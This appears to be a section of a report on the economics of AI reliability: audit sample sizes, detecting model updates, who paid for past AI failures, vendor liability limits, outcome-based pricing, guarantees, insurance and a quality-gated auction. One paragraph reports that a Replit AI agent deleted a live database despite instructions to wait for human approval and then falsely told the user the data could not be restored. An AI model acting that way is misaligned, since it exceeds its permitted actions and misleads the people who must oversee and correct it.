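| True error rate | Serious errors per week | Chance that an audit of 100 finds two or more |
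|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 20 | 26% |
| 2% | 40 | 60% |
| 5% | 100 | 96% |

A system exactly at the limit would produce two or more errors in about one audit in four, so this result alone is a poor reason to switch the system off, though it does justify auditing another 300 outputs from the same week. The manufacturer should judge these 300 separately, because it drew them only after the first sample looked bad.

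If the 300 additional outputs contain one serious error, the interval for the error rate is 0.06% to 1.9%, and the manufacturer can return to 100 audits a week. If they contain ten, the interval is 1.8% to 6.0%, entirely above the limit, and the manufacturer should check every output until it has found and fixed the cause. For results in between, it can keep auditing 400 a week until it has enough data to decide. At $30 a check, the regular audit costs $3,000 a week and the additional one $9,000.

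The manufacturer could also combine several weeks of audits. Four audits with two errors each give eight errors in 400 outputs, which narrows the interval to between 1.0% and 3.9%. This works only if the system and the type of work stayed the same for the whole month.

An audit that finds a low error rate also leaves errors in the rest of the week's work uncorrected. After the expert corrects the two errors, about 38 remain in use. If the system can flag doubtful outputs, the manufacturer could have experts check all of those and audit a random sample of the others. If the system flags 200 outputs and an audit of 100 of the remaining 1,800 finds two errors, about 36 errors lie outside the flagged group. Checking the flagged outputs has then helped much less than their number suggests.

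### When the vendor changes the model

A new model can be better on average but worse at one company's work. Pan and colleagues found that developers tailor their instructions, software and tests to the behaviour of a particular model, so switching to a newer one can break a working agent. For this reason, some teams kept the old model running beside the new one. Others avoided training a model on their own data because they would have to repeat the training with each new version.

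Comparing results before and after an update can be misleading if something else changed at the same time. He and colleagues tried to estimate how three model releases had affected developers' output. As a test, they added a fictitious release in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Developers were increasingly using AI throughout this period, so almost any date would have looked like a turning point. The company's records also didn't show which model each developer had used.

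Recording the model's version with every output would help, but customers don't always know it. Stenberg, for example, doesn't think Anthropic discloses which model its scanning service uses. Customers can still rerun the same set of old jobs every week and check whether the answers change.

Small audits are slow to detect a change. If an update doubles the rate of serious errors from 2% to 4%, the manufacturer would need to audit about 1,140 outputs from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 a week, auditing the outputs from after the update takes more than 11 weeks, and the vendor may change the model again in that time.

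A quicker method is to run both versions on the same work and have experts examine only the cases where the answers differ. Suppose the old and new models each read 2,000 contracts and give different notice dates for 150. Experts read those 150 and find that only the old model was right in 60, only the new one in 20, and neither in 70. The new model therefore made 40 more errors, which raises the error rate by two percentage points. A split of 60 to 20 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

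The comparison can't reveal errors that both models make, so the manufacturer still needs its random audits. It works best for short answers such as dates, because two versions of a long report will almost always differ. For an agent that pays refunds or sends notices, the company has to stop the second version from acting, or customers will get each refund or notice twice.

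## Refunds, guarantees and insurance: where failure has a price

Some errors get past every reviewer and audit, and someone has to pay for them. Public records show who paid for a few past failures, while vendors' contracts and guarantees show who would pay for future ones and how much money vendors are willing to risk on their own work.

### Who paid for three failures

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. A welfare academic noticed that the report cited books and articles that didn't exist, and a journalist told the department seven weeks after the report's date.

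The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has released the letters that followed. Deloitte conceded that generative AI had probably contributed to the errors, because staff had used it to complete citations and summarise a court case. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of A$97,587.11 because the contract tied that payment to a report of professional quality.

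Deloitte repaid the last instalment, which was 22% of the contract price. In a later apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it hadn't followed appropriate review procedures. The government got a corrected report and paid the remaining A$342,000 or so. Whether the report was worth the price depends on its recommendations, which Deloitte says the errors didn't affect. The refund is a poor measure of the damage because the payment schedule determined its size. If the last instalment had been A$20,000, the same argument would have supported refunding only that amount.

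Courts hold lawyers responsible for filing invented citations. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October.

| US entries in the database | Number |
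|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Involving lawyers | 587 |
| Involving lawyers, with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Involving lawyers, with a payment of more than $1 | 158 |

The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, counting both fines and the other side's legal fees. Many entries involve only a warning, and a lawyer who accepts responsibility may receive a lighter penalty. In *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, Law360 reports that a Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but none on a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

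Other people can lose money too. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case that the judge ended because of a lawyer's false citations. The lawyer also had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered the AI use. According to Charlotin, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's decision because the decision relied on authorities that didn't exist. Lawyers remain responsible even when they buy a specialist tool. Vaquill found that only 117 of the lawyers' entries named the tool, but roughly 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers.

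In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, whose software lets people build applications by describing them. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. It also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it himself, so his main loss was time. Replit's chief executive promised him a refund, NDTV reports, and announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones.

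Cases like these prove that a loss is possible and show who was held responsible, but they can't show how often it happens. Vaquill counted 361 American entries involving lawyers in 2026, up to 12 October. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers filed in that time. The entries would represent 0.36% of 100,000 filings, but only 0.004% of 10 million. The database also includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it.

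Even the trend is uncertain. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools for the decline and doesn't think there are that many cases overall. But the counts for the latest quarters may still grow. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 decisions at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from 2,334 leaves 944 from before 2026, so Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older decisions since then.

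### What standard contracts leave to the buyer

Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, requires customers in its *Master Services Agreement* to judge whether the agent's output suits their purposes. It accepts no liability for what happens if they use the output or fail to review it. ConductAtlas' *AI Output Disclaimer and User Responsibility* found similar clauses on 287 of 352 platforms, including Replit.

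Vendors also limit how much they will pay for any claim. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* quotes Replit's terms as of April 2026, which set the limit at the larger of $100 and the customer's payments over the previous 12 months. (Replit revised its terms in May.) The AI developer Cohere limits its liability to a year's fees.

Suppose the manufacturer pays $3 each for 200 contract reviews in a year, or $600 in total, and the system misses a renewal clause that costs the manufacturer $50,000. If liability is limited to one year's fees, the manufacturer can recover at most $600, or 1.2% of its loss. It may recover nothing if its agreement with the vendor also made it responsible for checking the work.

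A low liability limit is weak evidence that a vendor's work is bad, because vendors have a reasonable case for setting one. A company that charges $3 for a review doesn't know which contracts could cost the customer $50,000. If one review in 200 caused a loss of that size, full liability would add $250 to the cost of every review, and buyers with small contracts would be paying for protection they didn't need. The buyer knows which contracts matter and can have a lawyer read those.

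Two other common promises are of limited use to this buyer. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover certain losses, often from outsiders' claims, such as a copyright suit over AI-generated text, but that kind wouldn't cover a missed notice date. A *service credit* is a discount on a later bill if the service is down for longer than the contract allows. The buyer gets no credit if the system is online all month but misses ten clauses.

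### Ninety-nine cents per resolved case

Some customer-service vendors charge only when their AI agent succeeds. Fin, an agent from the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per "outcome", with a base plan of $49 a month that includes the first 50. Most outcomes are resolutions, meaning the customer either confirms that the answer helped or asks for no more help.

If the customer says nothing for 24 hours after an answer, Intercom assumes that the agent resolved the issue and charges for it. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Intercom doesn't charge when a customer asks for a person or doesn't reply to a question from the agent, but it does charge when a frustrated customer leaves after an answer. It also charges when the agent follows a procedure designed to end with a handoff to staff and, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*,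 when the agent rules out a sales prospect.

In the earlier example of refund requests, the agent closed 800 cases but resolved only 600, because 120 customers wrote in again and 80 gave up. Leaving out the base plan and any charge for the second attempts, the bill depends on how the 120 customers return:

| The 120 customers | Cases billed | Bill | Cost per real resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the same conversation | 680 | $673 | $1.12 |
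| Start a new conversation | 800 | $792 | $1.32 |

In both cases, the company pays for the 80 customers who gave up. If each would have brought in $50 of future profit, the company also loses $4,000, far more than the bill.

Paying per case moves the cost of some visible failures to the vendor, but the buyer still pays for failures that nobody reports. If an agent grants a refund the policy doesn't allow, the customer will probably thank it, which counts as a confirmed resolution. The vendor also earns nothing when its agent passes a hard case to staff, so it has some reason to let the agent keep trying. Intercom partly counters this by having its agent hand over the case, without charge, when it detects frustration.

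### What a guarantee reveals

Several vendors offer money back, or more, if their agent performs badly. The terms in the table come from Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), the page for Fin's "Million Dollar Guarantee", Richpanel's *50% Resolution Guarantee* and Fini (2024).

| Vendor | Who qualifies | When the vendor pays | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | New customers with at least 250 paid conversations in 90 days | The customer is dissatisfied | Fees for Fin, up to $1 million |
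| Intercom | Customers with over 250,000 conversations a month | The agent resolves under 65% | $1 million |
| Richpanel | New paying accounts | The agent resolves under 50% of eligible conversations within 30 days | Subscription fees for those 30 days |
| Fini | New customers with at least 1 million tickets a year and 100,000 AI-handled interactions in 90 days | The agent resolves under 90% of eligible queries | All fees for the 90 days |

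The $1 million limit on Intercom's refund affects almost no customers, because spending that much at list price would take more than a million outcomes in 90 days. The $1 million payment to large customers is a more serious commitment, and it is the only guarantee in the table under which the vendor could pay out more than it had charged. A customer with 250,000 conversations a month and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $161,000 a month at list price, so the payment would equal about six months of fees.

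When a guarantee promises that an AI agent will resolve a certain percentage of eligible conversations, the definition of "eligible" can matter more than the percentage. If an agent receives 10,000 conversations, the terms exclude 6,000, and the agent resolves 2,000 of the remaining 4,000, it meets a 50% target while resolving 20% of the total. A buyer should ask what share of its own past conversations would have been eligible.

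Fini says it needs 100,000 interactions for a statistically valid result, but a random sample of 1,000 would be enough to measure a 90% resolution rate to within about two percentage points. The requirement does more to exclude smaller customers than to make the measurement reliable.

A guarantee can be good evidence of quality if a bad vendor would lose money by offering it. Suppose two vendors each consider promising $10,000 to any customer whose agent resolves fewer than 65% of cases. The good vendor has a 2% chance of missing the target and the bad one has a 60% chance, so the promise costs the good vendor an average of $200 per customer and the bad one $6,000. If customers will pay $3,000 extra for a service with this guarantee, only the good vendor gains by offering it. But if the target is 30% and each vendor has a 1% chance of missing it, the promise costs either vendor an average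 of only $100 per customer. Both will offer it, so the guarantee won't help customers tell which vendor is better.

The guarantee is also evidence only of what it measures. These four depend on resolution rates or satisfaction in the customer's first few months, so they help with qualities customers notice quickly. A similar guarantee on contract reviews could expire long before the manufacturer found a wrong notice date. To take on that risk, the vendor would have to promise to pay for errors found years later, and a vendor with a short history may no longer exist by then.

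### Paying extra for a human check

Sellers can also charge more for work that a person has checked. Translation agencies, for example, sell machine translation either raw or corrected by a person. Suppose an agency charges $20 for the raw translation of a manual and $620 for the corrected one. Buyers who pay the extra $600 presumably expect the correction to be worth at least that much to them, and buyers who choose the raw translation presumably expect the correction to be worth less.

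Both versions start from the same machine translation, so a price gap like this is better evidence of what buyers will pay for checking than the gap between open and closed models, which may also reflect differences in ability. But the translation price gap doesn't show how many errors the editor catches, and most of it may cover the editor's wages.

Buyers can also pay for review and not get it. The Australian department wrote that it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from Deloitte, but an outsider was the first to find the false references. A buyer could ask for a record of corrections or test the reviewer with planted errors.

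### What an insurer needs to know

Insurance lets a company pay a fixed amount each year instead of facing a rare but large loss. The reinsurer Munich Re and the newer companies Armilla and AIUC sell cover for AI failures, while some general insurers have introduced exclusions for AI. Calculating a premium helps explain why insurers might disagree about covering this risk.

Suppose an AI system does 2,000 jobs a year. One job in 1,000 goes wrong, and one failure in 400 costs the company $200,000. The chance of such a loss in a given year is about

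2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/400 = 0.5%,

so the expected loss is $1,000 a year. If the insurer's costs and profit take up 35% of the premium, it has to charge about $1,540.

An insurer can test how often an AI system fails, but it can't learn from a benchmark how many failures will be expensive. That depends on how the customer uses the work and how soon someone notices the mistake.

Suppose the insurer has records of 400 similar failures, one of which cost $200,000. By Wilson's formula, the true share of expensive failures could be from 0.04% to 1.4%, so the expected loss could be from about $180 to $5,600 a year. If the insurer charges for the top of the range, customers who know that their own risk is low will go without insurance. The remaining customers will be riskier than average, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

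Uncertainty about the risk can raise the premium even when the average risk stays the same. An insurer with 1,000 such policies and a known risk of 0.5% expects five claims a year. To be 99% sure of paying them all, it needs enough money for 11. If the risk is the same for every customer but equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9%, the insurer still expects five claims but needs enough money for 16. If holding money beyond the expected claims costs 10% a year, this adds about $120 to each premium when the insurer knows the risk and $220 when it doesn't.

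A larger problem is that many customers may rely on the same model. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that a faulty update causes the $200,000 loss at all 1,000 companies. The expected loss per company is still $1,000, but the insurer could owe $200 million in a year when it collected $1.5 million in premiums. It would have to limit its total payout, exclude losses that many customers suffer at once or refuse to cover AI.

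Before setting a premium, an underwriter would want results from repeated tests on the kind of work the customer does, records of past losses and a list of what the system can do without approval. The underwriter would also need to know which model the customer uses and when the vendor plans to change it.

A certificate could provide some of the test results, but only for the version the certifier examined. A certifier paid by the vendor may also be tempted to make its test easy. An insurer has more reason to test properly, because it pays the claims if it gets the risk wrong.

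Insurance can also make buyers less careful. In an earlier example, a $30 check reduced the expected loss on a task from $100 to $10. A fully insured buyer could save $30 by skipping the check, but this would add $90 to the insurer's expected claims. If the buyer bears more than a third of each loss, checking saves the buyer money.

### An auction with a minimum quality

Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, propose a marketplace where buyers set a minimum quality and AI providers compete on price. The buyer also supplies a rule that scores every answer from 0 to 1. The platform then handles each query in four steps:

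1. It excludes providers whose average score is clearly below the minimum.
2. It sends the query to the lowest bidder among the rest, with an advantage for providers it has tried less often.
3. It pays the winner an amount based on the next-lowest bid.
4. It scores the answer and updates the winner's average.

The payment doesn't depend on the winner's own bid, so providers have no reason to exaggerate their costs. A provider that bids above its cost may lose a query that would have made it a profit, and one that bids below its cost may win a query at a loss. At first, and occasionally afterwards, the platform gives work to providers it has rarely tried and pays them the maximum price, so that it can learn how good they are.

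Rontogiannis and colleagues give an example with two equally good providers. One charges $0.06 per token and has costs of $0.01, while the other charges $0.07 and has costs of $0.04. A buyer would normally choose the cheaper one and pay $0.06. In the auction, the price falls to $0.04, where the provider with higher costs drops out.

In experiments with models from the Llama and Qwen families on mathematics and question answering, the cheapest qualified provider's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the minimum quality. The buyer's price depends on the second-cheapest qualified provider, so the winner can make a large profit despite competition if the runner-up's costs are much higher.

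The platform's "guaranteed" quality is only an average, and the platform needs a great many scores to detect rare failures. It excludes a provider only when the provider's average plus an allowance for chance is below the minimum. For N providers, m scored answers and a confidence level of 1 − δ, the allowance is

√[ln(2π²Nm² / 3δ) / 2m].

With five providers and 95% confidence, it shrinks as follows.

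| Scored answers | Allowance for chance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.101 |
| 10,000 | 0.035 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 |

Suppose a buyer requires 99.9% of answers to be right, and the cheapest provider gets 99% right. The platform would need to score about 190,000 of that provider's answers before excluding it. Until then, the provider could keep winning queries on price, and about 1,900 of its answers would be wrong, compared with the 190 the buyer would accept. The rule of three requires far fewer trials because it applies to one system with a clean record, while this allowance has to hold for every provider at every point in time.

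The method also assumes that each provider's quality stays the same. Suppose a provider averages 0.95 over 10,000 answers and then switches to a cheaper model that averages 0.85. If the minimum is 0.90, the platform would need more than 23,000 further answers to exclude the provider, because the old scores still count. Giving more weight to recent scores would speed this up but make the average less precise.

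The auction suits tasks that a program can score cheaply, such as mathematics problems with known answers. A person has to score contract reviews, and at $30 per review, scoring 190,000 would cost $5.7 million.
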